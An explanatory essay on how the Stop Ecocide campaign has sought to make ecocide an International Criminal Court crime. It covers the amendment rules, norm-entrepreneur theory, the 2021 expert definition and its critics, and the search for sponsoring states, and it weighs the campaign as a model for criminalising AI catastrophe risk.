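# The Stop Ecocide campaign as a model for making AI risk a crime

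## What is the Stop Ecocide campaign, and what is a norm entrepreneur?

Stop Ecocide International is a small advocacy group that wants the severe destruction of nature to become an international crime, alongside genocide and war crimes. With its charitable arm, the Stop Ecocide Foundation, it lobbies governments to add the crime to the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). People who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence might likewise try to make it a crime to risk one. Whether this approach would suit them depends on how new international crimes come about, which is partly through treaty law and largely through persuasion.

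The campaign now uses "ecocide" to mean severe and either widespread or long-term destruction of the natural environment. The Rome Statute already covers environmental damage, but only as a war crime and under a much stricter test. The damage must be all three of widespread, long-term and severe, the attacker must have known that it would be, and it must clearly outweigh the military advantage. The clause does not cover peacetime damage, such as a mining executive ruining a river basin.

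The word "ecocide" came out of the Vietnam War, when American forces sprayed the herbicide Agent Orange over forests and farmland. Arthur Galston, a plant biologist, condemned the spraying in 1970 and asked the United Nations to outlaw ecocide. In the following decades the UN's International Law Commission, a body of jurists that drafts treaties and codes, worked on a list of crimes against the peace and security of mankind. One version included an article against "wilful and severe damage to the environment", in peace as well as in war. The Commission dropped the article in 1996. Jojo Mehta, who leads the Stop Ecocide campaign, wrote in *Ecocide as an atrocity crime* (2019) that it did so without explanation, and passed on a suspicion that states with an interest in nuclear arms were behind the change. But member governments had strongly opposed the article because they doubted that environmental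 harm could threaten peace and security at all, and their opposition is a simpler explanation.

### The court and its amendment rule

Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the ICC has jurisdiction only over "natural persons", so it can try a company's chief executive but not the company. The court covers four crimes: war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and the crime of aggression, which is roughly launching an illegal war (Quell 2026, *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*). As a court of last resort, it takes a case only when a country cannot or will not prosecute. Mehta expects this arrangement to work well for ecocide. Governments seldom prosecute their own leaders for war crimes, but the typical ecocide defendant would be a business executive, and national courts could handle many of those cases.

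Any state that has joined the Rome Statute (a "state party") may propose a new crime by sending a text to the UN Secretary-General. At least three months later, the Assembly of States Parties, the court's legislative body, decides by a simple majority of those present and voting whether to discuss the proposal. The Assembly tries to adopt proposals by consensus. If it can't reach one, adoption requires the votes of two thirds of all states parties, so abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting no.

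Once adopted, a new crime takes effect under Article 121(5) only for the states parties that accept it, one year after each ratifies. The court may not try the crime if it is committed by nationals of a member that has not accepted the amendment, or on that member's territory. A government can therefore vote for an ecocide crime and still protect its own oil executives from prosecution for it by never ratifying. Oddly, the clause does not protect nationals of countries outside the court. On a plain reading, an American who committed ecocide in a country that had accepted the crime could face trial, unless the amendment ruled that out, as the one on aggression does.

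The number of votes needed currently takes some calculation because the United States is pressing members to leave the ICC. Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries Withdrawal from ICC Betrays Victims* (2026) records formal notices from Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali in June 2026. Venezuela and Chad announced their withdrawal in late July, according to Justice Info's *ICC concerned after Chad, Venezuela withdraw*, and The Express Tribune's *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) adds Nauru and Tajikistan. But a withdrawal takes effect at least a year after the UN receives the notice. The United Nations' *Tajikistan* (2026) notification gives 20 November 2027 as that country's last day as a member. Hungary was due to leave in June 2026 but changed its mind four days before the deadline, according to the United Nations' *Hungary* (2026) notification.

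So all seven states that are leaving still count as members, and the court had 125 members in early December 2026. A two-thirds majority is therefore 84 votes. If the seven leave and no state joins, membership will fall to 118 and the majority needed to 79 votes.

The pressure also has more immediate effects. According to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026), this year's session moved from New York to The Hague, partly because US sanctions and visa restrictions would have limited who could attend. Stop Ecocide is asking states to add a fifth crime to the court's jurisdiction while some of them are deciding whether to remain members.

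### From Polly Higgins to a campaign

Polly Higgins, a British barrister, brought the word ecocide back into legal discussion. In 2010 she sent the International Law Commission a definition. Stop Ecocide International's *Polly Higgins* shortens it to "extensive loss, damage or destruction of ecosystems" that severely diminishes the inhabitants' peaceful enjoyment of their territory. The full definition covered damage "by human agency or by other causes", which seems to include natural disasters such as cyclones. Higgins also wanted strict liability, so a court could convict without proof that the defendant had intended or foreseen the harm.

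The Commission did not take up the proposal, which would have fit poorly with the ICC's existing crimes because they generally require intent and knowledge. Mehta calls the defendant's state of mind the historic sticking point in defining ecocide, because most of the destruction is a side effect of the pursuit of profit. Requiring intent would leave almost no one guilty, while requiring no particular state of mind would make a great many people guilty, including some who took every reasonable care. In 2016, Higgins moved to a middle position based on recklessness or negligence.

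Other attempts fared little better. In 2011, lawyers staged a mock ecocide trial at the UK Supreme Court, with Michael Mansfield prosecuting, which worked well as a demonstration. A European citizens' initiative launched in 2012 fell short of the million signatures it needed. Higgins found that wealthy governments did not intend to help, and in 2019 the British government said it did not recognise the term. Large environmental organisations also avoided getting involved. The work depended on confidential diplomacy with an uncertain outcome, which is hard to justify to members or foundations.

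Because every ICC member has one vote, whatever its size, Higgins turned instead to the small island states of the Pacific, which climate change threatens most directly. To pay for the work, she and Mehta founded a non-profit company in 2017 and launched the public campaign that became Stop Ecocide. Supporters signed up as "Earth Protectors" and paid into a fund for the legal and diplomatic work. Mehta counted more than 14,500 of them by the end of 2019, and some of their money paid for Pacific delegations to attend the Assembly, where the islands previously had no presence.

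Higgins died of cancer in April 2019 and Mehta took over. The Foundation was set up in November of that year, according to Stop Ecocide International's *About us*. It commissioned an expert panel, which in 2021 published the definition now in use. In September 2024, Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed ecocide as a crime at the ICC. Mehta suggested in 2019 that an amendment could take less than five years, but seven years later diplomats are still discussing it.

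### How a new norm spreads

Political scientists call people like Higgins norm entrepreneurs, meaning people or groups who work to persuade states and others to accept a new standard of behaviour. The standard account of their work is Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A sense of "oughtness" separates norms from other rules. People who break a norm meet disapproval, or at least feel that they owe an explanation. When the United States kept land mines in South Korea, its officials took care to explain why. Finnemore and Sikkink take those explanations as evidence that a norm against mines already existed, even though American conduct had not changed. They deliberately define norms separately from behaviour so that scholars can ask whether a norm affects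 behaviour without assuming the answer.

They describe a life cycle in three stages. In the first, emergence, entrepreneurs try to convince a critical mass of states. They name a problem and frame it so that what used to look normal looks wrong, and they usually need an organisation to work from. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the suffering at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues then had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. In most cases an emerging norm also has to become part of international rules before it can spread widely, because written rules settle what counts as a violation and how states should respond. An ICC amendment would do this for ecocide. Some norms spread without a treaty, though, as votes for women did around the world.

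In the next stage, the cascade, states that adopted the norm early press others to follow. The others imitate them out of some mixture of pressure to conform, desire for international legitimacy and their leaders' self-esteem. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm, just as hardly anyone now debates whether slavery is useful.

A tipping point separates emergence from the cascade, and Finnemore and Sikkink observe that it rarely comes before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. Their best evidence is women's suffrage, which took from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those that existed at the time. About 48 more gave women the vote in the next twenty years. Until 1930 every country that did so was under strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards some did so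 with no domestic pressure. The land-mine ban spread much faster. It had the support of 60 states by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had signed the treaty that December.

A third of the United Nations' 193 members is now 65 states. An ICC amendment needs 84 votes, so a norm against ecocide could in principle reach its tipping point some time before the amendment had enough votes to pass.

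Some states matter more than others, however, and Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's purpose would suffer without it. Countries that neither made nor used land mines did little for the ban by joining, whereas France and Britain, which both produced them, may have helped set off the cascade. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. No single state has a veto, though, and the land-mine ban spread after the United States had refused to sign. Vanuatu may be critical to the ecocide norm because of its moral standing, but it plainly isn't in the first sense, since very little of the world's large-scale environmental destruction happens there or is directed by companies based there. China, India, Russia and the United States, which would be critical by almost any measure, have never joined the court.

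Finnemore and Sikkink offer the one-third figure only as a tentative hypothesis. They concede that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will, and they note that many emerging norms never reach a tipping point.

### The people who defend the old rule

In *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, Bloomfield (2015) argues that scholars had mostly studied norms that succeeded. Their accounts treated resistance chiefly as something campaigners overcame, which made it look weaker than it is. Bloomfield calls those who defend the existing rules "norm antipreneurs". He argues that they have tactical and strategic advantages when those rules are well entrenched, and that earlier studies underrated these advantages. He also describes positions between entrepreneur and antipreneur. A "competitor entrepreneur" wants a different kind of change, while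 a "creative resister" is closer to the defenders but is not implacable.

One case he discusses shows how the defence can work. Labour and human rights activists tried to establish global labour standards for vulnerable workers in poorer countries. Opponents, mainly from the developing world, answered with a moral claim that was already well established, that the rich North was imposing its will and presenting protectionism as morality, and the activists largely failed.

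Antipreneurs appear early in the history of ecocide. The governments that opposed the environmental article in the 1990s were defending the existing rules, and so was Britain when it declined to recognise the word. The ICC's procedure favours antipreneurs because supporters of the new crime must gather 84 votes and then a separate ratification from each country, while an opponent can do nothing and still be counted against it.

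### Bohuslav Ečer and the crime of aggression

Entrenched rules do sometimes change. The crime of aggression, one of the ICC's four crimes, owes a good deal to Bohuslav Ečer, a little-known Czech lawyer and former deputy mayor of Brno who fled the Nazi occupation. In 1942, in exile in Nice, he wrote a master's thesis by hand, arguing that launching the war was itself a crime, separate from any atrocities committed during it, and that an international court should try the leaders responsible. He reached London that October with limited English and few contacts.

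Most of the lawyers he met there thought he was wrong. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 had condemned war but mentioned neither crimes nor penalties, and an old principle forbids punishing people for acts that were not criminal at the time. Heads of state also had immunity from foreign courts. Churchill favoured shooting the leading Nazis without a trial. Ečer replied that German conduct had gone beyond anything the old doctrines were designed for, so the Allies would have to make new law and apply it retroactively.

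He argued this first at the London International Assembly, an unofficial forum, and then at the United Nations War Crimes Commission, where he represented the Czechoslovak government-in-exile. By January 1945 he had attended 150 meetings. In 1944 most of the Commission still held that starting the war had not been illegal, and he wrote the minority report. But his arguments reached Murray Bernays, an American officer drafting US policy on war crimes, and through him Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor. The Nuremberg Charter of 1945 made individuals criminally responsible for planning and waging aggressive war.

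It is debatable how much of that was Ečer's doing, since others, including the Soviet jurist Aron Trainin, were working on the same problem. His case does show that the person who thinks up a norm may not be the person who gets it adopted. Dunant did both, but Ečer needed Bernays and Jackson, who had the rank to be heard. The label "norm entrepreneur" tends to obscure this difference, and scholars have since stretched it to cover the European Union, Microsoft and the actress Mia Farrow. Ečer also had help that no campaigner today can count on. The Allies had won the war and held the defendants, and persuading one powerful government was most of what was needed. Agreement among many states took far longer, and the ICC could not try anyone for aggression until 2018.

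### Why anyone connects this with AI

An AI risk crime would make it an offence to knowingly create a risk of catastrophe by developing or deploying AI. It resembles ecocide mainly in who would be prosecuted. In both cases, the feared harm is a by-product of ordinary commercial activity and could cross borders, and a fairly small number of executives make the decisions that lead to it. Compensation would repair little of the harm, which is a reason to want a law that deters people from causing it.

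Mehta argues for the ICC route partly because a country that bans ecocide on its own worries about its competitiveness, while countries that act together face the same rules and can be bolder. Almost the same argument applies to AI, because governments that hesitate to restrain their own AI companies worry about becoming less competitive than their rivals.

A new crime might also matter even if the court never convicted anyone. Symbolic criminalisation means making or proposing a crime chiefly for what it declares, without expecting many prosecutions. The ecocide campaign would not describe itself that way, since Mehta says the law would be a real deterrent. But she also argues that criminal law marks out what a society will tolerate, and that attitudes would begin to shift as soon as some states proposed the crime. That shift would not depend on trials, which could be few. A treaty has banned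 environmental damage in war since 1977, and prosecutions for it remain very rare.

One weakness of the parallel is that the catastrophe an AI risk crime is meant to prevent has not happened, while ecocide campaigners can show a government a poisoned river or a cleared forest. AI experts also disagree about how likely the catastrophe is, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the risk was real and that the defendant knew it.

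## How did a small foundation get a definition that states would use?

By 2020 the Stop Ecocide campaign had paying supporters and allies among Pacific island states, but it had no text that a government was ready to send to the UN Secretary-General. Polly Higgins's 2010 definition, which included strict liability, had not been adopted. The Stop Ecocide Foundation, which the campaign had set up in the Netherlands, asked twelve lawyers to write a replacement rather than drafting one itself.

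### Assembling the Panel

Parliamentarians in Sweden's governing parties requested the definition, according to UCLA Law's *Ecocide*. The Foundation could therefore show eminent lawyers that it was not alone in its interest in a law. In late 2020 it convened the Independent Expert Panel for the Legal Definition of Ecocide, chaired by Philippe Sands and Dior Fall Sow. Sands, a barrister and professor at University College London, had written a well-known book on the origins of genocide and crimes against humanity as legal ideas. Sow was a former prosecutor from Senegal who had also worked as a jurist for the United Nations.

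The Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021) lists the other ten. Three of them had experience in the institutions that handle new international crimes. Tuiloma Neroni Slade of Samoa had been a judge at the ICC, Alex Whiting had coordinated prosecutions there, and Charles Jalloh of Sierra Leone sat on the International Law Commission. Pablo Fajardo from Ecuador and Syeda Rizwana Hasan from Bangladesh were environmental lawyers, and Christina Voigt taught law in Oslo. Valérie Cabanes, a French jurist, had presented her own ecocide proposal in 2013.

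Kate Mackintosh, one of the Panel's two deputy chairs, ran the Promise Institute for Human Rights at UCLA's law school. In 2020 the institute held a symposium on climate change that closed with a discussion of how international criminal law might protect the environment. The symposium led to a working group, which later began working with the Panel.

The members met remotely five times between January and June 2021, and smaller groups did the research and drafting in between. A public consultation brought in hundreds of ideas, including some from youth, faith and indigenous groups. The Panel agreed on a text and launched it in June. The Foundation published no budget or list of funders with the text, but the work was probably cheap by the standards of international lawmaking, since nobody had to travel and UCLA law students helped.

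### What the definition covers

The Panel drafted ecocide as a new Article 8 ter of the Rome Statute. It is brief enough that Mackintosh (2021), in *200 Words to Save the Planet*, could advertise its length in her title. Ecocide means committing "unlawful or wanton acts" while knowing of a "substantial likelihood" that they will severely damage the environment, and that the damage will also be either widespread or long-term. The rest defines the terms:

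- Severe damage is very serious harm to any element of the environment, which runs from the ice caps to outer space.
- Widespread damage reaches beyond a limited area, crosses a border, or affects a whole ecosystem, a whole species or a large number of people.
- Long-term damage is irreversible, or too great for nature to repair within a reasonable time.

A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused knew the act was likely to cause serious environmental damage, and that the act was "unlawful or wanton". Suppose the director of a copper mine approves a waste dam after his engineers tell him it is likely to fail and poison a river for decades. That meets the first test. If the dam breaks national safety law, it also meets the second, and the court need not weigh the damage against the benefits. If every permit is in order, the prosecutor must show that the director recklessly disregarded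 damage "clearly excessive in relation to the social and economic benefits anticipated". The court would then have to weigh the harm to the river against the copper, the jobs and the tax revenue.

The Panel defined ecocide as a crime of endangerment, so a person is guilty if they knowingly create the danger, whatever happens afterwards. For example, someone who knowingly created the danger of a dam failing could be guilty even if it never failed. An AI risk crime would have to work in the same way, because courts would need to be able to act before a catastrophe.

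### Wording that states already knew

The Panel wrote its definition with the votes of ICC members in mind. *Ecocide as a fifth international crime* (Voigt, 2023) lists a "realistic approach" and the "use of familiar concepts" among the Panel's choices. The layout follows the Rome Statute's article on crimes against humanity. The three adjectives for the damage, the weighing of harm against advantage and the focus on danger all come from the existing war crime against the environment. "Wanton" comes from the war crime of destroying property. A diplomat who objects to any of these features has to explain why his government accepted that feature when joining the court.

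The Panel worked from two older treaties but departed from them where copying them would have made the crime too broad or too narrow. The first, ENMOD (1976), bans using environmental modification as a weapon. The second, Additional Protocol I (1977), is part of the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war.

| | ENMOD | Additional Protocol I | 2021 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of damage needed | Any one of the three | All three | Severe, plus one of the other two |
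| "Widespread" | Several hundred square kilometres | Thousands of square kilometres | No figure |
| "Long-term" | Months or a season | Decades | No figure |

The Panel dropped the figures because a minimum area would exclude the poisoning of thousands of people in one city and would make no sense for damage to the climate.

The mental element was harder to settle. Most judges and commentators take the Rome Statute's default requirement of intent and knowledge to mean awareness that the harm is nearly certain, and few executives are ever nearly certain of a disaster. Higgins and Cabanes had both solved this problem by removing the mental element. Cabanes's 2013 proposal would have allowed conviction "without consideration of the state of mind". The Panel, which included Cabanes, settled on knowledge of a substantial likelihood of harm. This requires prosecutors to prove more than either campaigner's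 text did, but less than the court's default does.

The Panel's largest concession was to weigh damage against benefits. Its commentary gives housing developments and transport links as examples of useful things that can do severe and lasting damage, and the Panel held that criminal law must leave room for legitimate development. The Panel covered wanton acts as well as illegal ones to reach some of the damage that governments permit, since international environmental law contains few outright bans and national laws vary a great deal.

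Voigt has defended these choices more openly than anyone else on the Panel. *Stop Ecocide International's Blueprint for Ecocide Is Compromised by Anthropocentrism* (Winter, 2023) quotes her list of the considerations that guided the Panel, which begins with "pragmatism and realism" and puts environmental integrity fourth out of five. Voigt grants that a definition centred wholly on nature might have sent a stronger signal, but thinks it would have had less chance of adoption. She also says the Panel did not want to "leapfrog" national law. A rule that ignored what countries permit would have burdened poorer countries most, where environmental law is generally looser.

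### What the defendant has to know

Kevin Jon Heller, a specialist in international criminal law, responded to the launch almost at once in *Skeptical Thoughts on the Proposed Crime of “Ecocide” (That Isn’t)* (Opinio Juris, 2021). He noticed that the article uses the word "knowledge" while the commentary calls the same standard recklessness or *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law term for going ahead despite a risk one has foreseen and accepted. The states that negotiated the Rome Statute had overwhelmingly opposed recklessness. Heller suspected that the Panel was hiding it under a more acceptable name, and wrote that states "are not going to be fooled".

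Winter makes nearly the opposite complaint. He argues that because the article requires knowledge, judges could not convict for mere recklessness without punishing people for something the law had not clearly forbidden. Neither criticism seriously weakens the core sentence. A prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant knew a risk existed, and someone can know that without knowing that the damage will follow. Heller has a point about candour, though, and Voigt added to the confusion by suggesting it might be enough that the defendant could have learned of the danger from public data. That standard is closer to negligence, and the wording doesn't support it.

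His other point about the mental element is more serious. For a lawful act, the defendant must know of the likely damage and be reckless about whether it is excessive. Heller thinks prosecutors would find recklessness nearly impossible to prove, since it seems to require that the defendant himself judged the project not worth the damage. A mine director who sincerely believes that copper matters more than a river might therefore have a defence. Heller would instead ask whether a reasonable person would have known that the damage was clearly excessive. This would close the gap, but it introduces a negligence standard, which states would probably like even less than recklessness.

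### Weighing damage against benefit

But Heller objected mainly to weighing benefits at all. As he summed up the Panel's position, knowingly destroying nature would be a crime "only if humans don't have a good enough reason to destroy it". His preferred definition removes the words "unlawful or wanton", so anyone who knowingly runs the risk would be guilty, however useful the project.

Voigt replied on Twitter that his version would cover every new railway, motorway, school and hospital, perhaps even wind and solar farms, and would be "the best guarantee" that the initiative failed. Heller answered in Opinio Juris' *Ecocide and Anthropocentric Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2021) that building a school does not threaten severe and widespread damage, and that careful planning can keep an offshore wind farm from doing so. He is surely right about the school. If a useful project cannot avoid such damage,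 he thinks knowingly going ahead with it should be a crime. In a later post on Völkerrechtsblog, he described adoption of the Panel's text as "little more than international-law greenwashing".

Darryl Robinson, a Canadian law professor, has made a better case for Voigt's side. In *Experts must confront challenging aspects of defining ecocide*, he imagines two companies. One emits 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for trivial benefits. The other emits 18 million tonnes, but it supplies something that hundreds of millions of people cannot do without, no cleaner method exists, and it does all it can to limit the damage. A definition based only on impact treats the second company as the worse offender. Such a definition could also leave the environment worse off. The operator of a large city's waste system causes far more damage than any one resident, but without it, tens of millions of people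 dumping their own rubbish would cause even more. Robinson also doubts that criminal courts are the right place to redesign energy and food systems, since criminal law is supposed to be the last resort.

All this supports having some test of wrongfulness, as Robinson calls it, though he says he neither defends nor attacks the Panel's version. He also doesn't claim to have shown that the activities he describes would count as "severe". Matthew Gillett and Rohit Gupta challenge him on this point in *Of Ecocide and Misanthropy* (Opinio Juris, 2026), arguing that ecocide is about acute harm by a single actor or group and would not cover the ordinary footprint of a whole sector. Robinson replies in *The Improved Ecocide Conversation Begins* (2026) that his examples are single actors, each serving tens or hundreds of millions of people.

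Gillett and Gupta are more worried that a judge would weigh the damage against the social and economic benefits only afterwards, so a defendant could not know beforehand whether he was committing a crime. The war crimes that the Panel borrowed from have the same problem, but there the judge weighs damage against military advantage, which the law of war defines fairly narrowly, while nobody has defined "social and economic benefits". Gillett would excuse conduct only if a competent national authority had approved it and it strictly complied with international law, especially environmental law.

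Robinson agrees with much of this. He had drafted the relevant clause of a rival definition by a group of experts at the Promise Institute, and Gillett's text draws heavily on that definition. So the two sides nearly agree on a defence for people who follow the rules. Such a defence is clearer than the Panel's balancing test, but it gives a good deal of power to whoever issues the permits. A government that wants a mine can license it, and international law has few bans that could override the licence. Winter sees the same problem in the Panel's reference to "unlawful" acts. He expects it to bring the loopholes of national law into international law and to tempt poorer countries to compete for investment by offering weak rules.

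Killean's "critical defense" of the crime, *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?*, takes a position between Heller's and the Panel's. She would keep a balancing test for most damage but ask whether it was "excessive" instead of "clearly excessive". Some harms, such as the extinction of a species or the complete destruction of a unique ecosystem, might be criminal whatever the benefit. Additional Protocol I provides a precedent, since under it no military advantage justifies damage that is widespread, long-term and severe. Her scheme meets most of Robinson's concerns while setting the limit that Heller wanted. But it would also criminalize an official who approved a hydroelectric dam knowing that it would probably wipe out a species of fish, which could put off governments that depend on hydropower. Killean is not optimistic about the chances of such changes.

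### Whether the definition is too vague

A comment in ICC Forum's *Why the IEPs Draft Definition of Ecocide Cannot Work* applies the wording to the Nam Theun 2 dam in Laos, completed in 2010. The dam can generate 1,070 megawatts, but it also flooded forest, damaged fisheries and displaced more than 6,000 indigenous people. Two competent prosecutors could reach opposite conclusions about every term in the definition. Whether the project was "wanton" depends on whether one counts the benefits to the government, the investors or the people who had to move. The damage to the river might or might not be "widespread", and some of it will heal much sooner than the rest.

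Under Article 22 of the Rome Statute, judges must resolve an ambiguity in favour of the accused, so vague wording is more likely to let guilty people go free or lead prosecutors not to bring the case. It also weakens deterrence, because a company can't tell what is forbidden. Still, the Panel's terms are clearer than the existing law. The environmental war crime uses "widespread", "long-term" and "severe" without defining them, and Heller, despite his other complaints, did not object to the Panel's definitions of the three words.

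The ICC Forum comment proposes deleting "wanton" and relying on the prosecutor not to pursue unsuitable cases. This is an odd remedy for unpredictability, since it leaves the same judgement to an official's discretion instead of a published text. Its other proposal, a list of prohibited acts ending with a catch-all clause, is stronger. The Promise Institute's draft has such a list, which includes the large-scale destruction of habitats, illegal trafficking in hazardous waste and conduct that contributes significantly to dangerous climate change.

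The Panel considered a list but rejected it because, according to Voigt, members feared that it would be too limiting and would seem to excuse whatever it left out. But the definition of crimes against humanity is a list that ends with a general category, "other inhumane acts", which ICC appeal judges have accepted as precise enough, as Gillett (2025) points out in *‘Human, all too human’*. The better argument for the Panel's choice may be political. If a list included climate change, every oil-producing state would have an obvious entry to strike out, whereas a general formula lets each government imagine that the crime applies only to other states.

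### Has the court absorbed the campaign?

Gillett's article treats the definition as a possible case of co-optation, in which an institution absorbs a movement for change without giving it much of what it wanted. He distinguishes assimilative co-optation, in which the institution carries on as before and the movement gives up its core purpose to get in, from strategic co-optation, in which each side keeps what is essential to it. The part of the ecocide movement that values nature for its own sake needs, at minimum, a crime that protects the environment whether or not any human suffers. The court needs the new crime not to undermine its basic principles or its ability to try the existing crimes.

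Gillett thinks the Panel leaned towards assimilation, because social and economic benefits can outweigh almost any amount of damage to nature. That is a fair description of how the definition treats lawful acts, but not unlawful ones. Someone who illegally destroyed an uninhabited reef could be guilty under the 2021 text without harming anybody, whatever the benefit to humans. The campaign therefore kept Gillett's minimum, but only for acts that some law already forbids, which may not cover much because most environmental destruction is legal.

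Winter blames the compromises on the Panel's lack of a mandate from states. In his view it was in effect a sub-committee of an NGO, and it diluted the crime in the hope of pleasing them. He expected governments that wanted change to find the result too weak and the rest to find it too strong, and he would prefer that the International Law Commission try again. But the Commission would face the same governments, and in 1996, despite having the official standing that the Panel lacked, it dropped its stand-alone environmental crime and kept only a war crime. No state had taken up the Panel's proposal when Winter wrote, but Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa took its definition to the ICC the following year.

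### What the Panel added, and how independent it was

The Panel gave the definition a credibility that the Foundation could not have got by hiring one competent lawyer to draft a passable article. A foreign ministry that receives a draft from a pressure group has to work out whether it is serious, and ministries had less reason to doubt this one because the Panel included a former ICC judge and a former ICC prosecutions coordinator. The Panel also delivered the text in the form a proposal needs, with a new preamble paragraph, the addition to the list of crimes and a commentary citing precedents for most of its choices. A small state with few lawyers could submit it almost unchanged.

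The twelve outside lawyers also made concessions that the campaign, which had grown up around Higgins, would have found awkward to make itself. The crime now required a guilty mind and took economic benefits into account. These changes looked like professional advice because they came from lawyers.

The three Pacific states most likely put forward the Panel's definition because an organisation worked full-time to take it to governments. Good drafting and prominent supporters do not fully explain their choice, since the Promise Institute's text was more precise, came from a respected law school and had Robinson, among others, behind it.

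The Foundation also convened the Panel. Its chair, Jojo Mehta, is listed among the Panel's members as convenor, the Foundation published the commentary, and the Panel dedicated its work partly to Higgins. Cabanes had advocated for the crime for years. These ties don't seem to have dictated the wording, and the best evidence is that the definition fell far short of what many supporters of an ecocide law wanted. But the Foundation had asked for a "practical and effective definition", so the Panel never had to consider whether the world needed the crime. In *Ecocide*, a sceptical essay, Karnavas, a lawyer who practises in the international courts, asks whether the concept is ill-conceived. A government with the same doubt would not find it examined in the Panel's work.

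## How did the campaign win over parliaments and governments, and how far has it got?

In June 2021 the campaign had a text but could not submit it. It needed an ICC member state to sponsor the text, and then 84 votes. Some of its people lobby diplomats, while its volunteers try to get ecocide into national law. The two efforts support each other, since a government that already punishes ecocide at home has less reason to vote against it in The Hague.

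### Support inside countries

Stop Ecocide International has volunteer groups in more than 45 countries and regional teams for Africa and the Spanish-speaking world. In several African countries its representatives have the title "diplomatic liaison", which suggests that they spend more time lobbying ministries than holding rallies. This network is a cheap way for a small organisation to get a hearing from many governments. Some of the effort may be wasted, because the campaign has liaisons for Mali and Niger, which are both leaving the International Criminal Court.

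The Ecocide Alliance links members of parliament who want ecocide recognised as a crime. Lawmakers also hear about it from other organisations, such as Parliamentarians for Global Action (PGA), a separate network that promotes the ICC in general. PGA's *Rome Statute Campaign Update* (2025) mentions ecocide among the topics of a briefing for lawmakers in Ecuador that October.

Another tactic is to get ecocide into a party's programme. Finland's Social Democrats adopted it at their congress in May 2026, and Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News* describes them as the country's largest party. Denmark's Radikale Venstre, which belongs to the governing coalition, followed in September. A party policy doesn't bind a government, but it is much easier to get than a law, and it may help when the party next negotiates a coalition agreement.

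The campaign can supply much of the bill for a lawmaker who wants to introduce one. It runs a legal advice centre with the Promise Institute and others, and it has developed model laws. Stop Ecocide International's *Where Ecocide Law Is Happening* describes a regional model law for the Americas, where experts from 14 Latin American countries launched a legal framework in October 2026. Ready-made text is most useful to opposition members and small parliaments, which have few lawyers of their own. But it also makes bills so easy to introduce that the number introduced is a poor guide to how many will pass.

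The campaign has separate networks for business leaders (the Ecocide Law Alliance), religious groups (Faith for Ecocide Law) and young people. Endorsements from companies help to rebut the charge that the law is anti-business, and a bishop may reach conservatives who would ignore an environmental group. But the companies that sign up presumably have the least to fear from the law, so their support is weak evidence of how an oil or mining company would react.

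### Finding states to sponsor the crime

Higgins had already begun courting the Pacific islands. On 3 December 2019, Vanuatu's ambassador John Licht told the full Assembly of States Parties that acts causing severe environmental damage should count as crimes. This was a speech, although Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Rome Statute of the International Crime Court* calls it a formal proposal, and the Panel that would write a text did not yet exist. According to *Vanuatu's Proposal to Make Ecocide a Crime Under International Law* (Johnson, 2025), the Maldives joined Vanuatu in asking other members to support an amendment.

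Once the definition was ready, Vanuatu, Samoa and Bangladesh co-hosted its presentation at the Assembly's next session, an event that Stop Ecocide International's *20th session of the Assembly of States Parties* describes as historic. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa submitted a formal proposal almost three years later, on 9 September 2024. Bangladesh and the Maldives did not sponsor it. A government can easily host an event or make a speech, and neither commits it to defending a treaty amendment line by line.

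On 31 October 2024 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) became the first African state to openly support making ecocide a crime. Nigeria followed in May 2025, and the Republic of Congo and Burundi in July, according to *Paper on Ecocide for presentation at the ICCBA General Assembly* (Weiss, Ruiz and colleagues, 2025), a briefing by the ecocide working group of the ICC's bar association. Burundi left the ICC in 2017 and cannot vote, so its support helps less than it might seem to. The DRC's support is more significant because the country has most of the Congo Basin rainforest and a large mining industry, so ecocide could actually happen there.

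### Vanuatu's ambassador on the campaign's board

Odo Tevi, who became Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations in 2014, is a director of Stop Ecocide International. The campaign also lists Vanuatu's honorary consul in the Netherlands, where the ICC is based, among its people. It lists Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh too, a law professor who acted for Vanuatu in its climate case at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states.

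The campaign gives Vanuatu, which has a tiny diplomatic service, access to specialist lawyers, press attention and contacts in dozens of countries. In return, the campaign gets the support of a government that has unusual moral authority on climate change and can submit amendments and speak in closed meetings. But this arrangement also lets opponents describe the proposal as an advocacy group's text, introduced by a country whose ambassador helps to run the group.

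That description would be accurate but would understate Vanuatu's initiative. Vanuatu also led the diplomacy behind the ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which confirmed that states have binding duties to protect the climate. A Pacific movement had started that effort, and more than 130 countries supported or co-sponsored it. With this record, Vanuatu had little need for an outside group to interest it in international law. But the comparison is discouraging for the ecocide proposal, which began with two co-sponsors. Nobody can be imprisoned under an advisory opinion, so governments could support it at much less risk.

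### The proposal at the court

The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024) reproduces the Panel's definition word for word. Diplomats in the working group review proposals before the Assembly takes them up. Vanuatu introduced the definition there in September 2024 and in November presented draft "elements of crimes", a list of what a prosecutor would have to prove.

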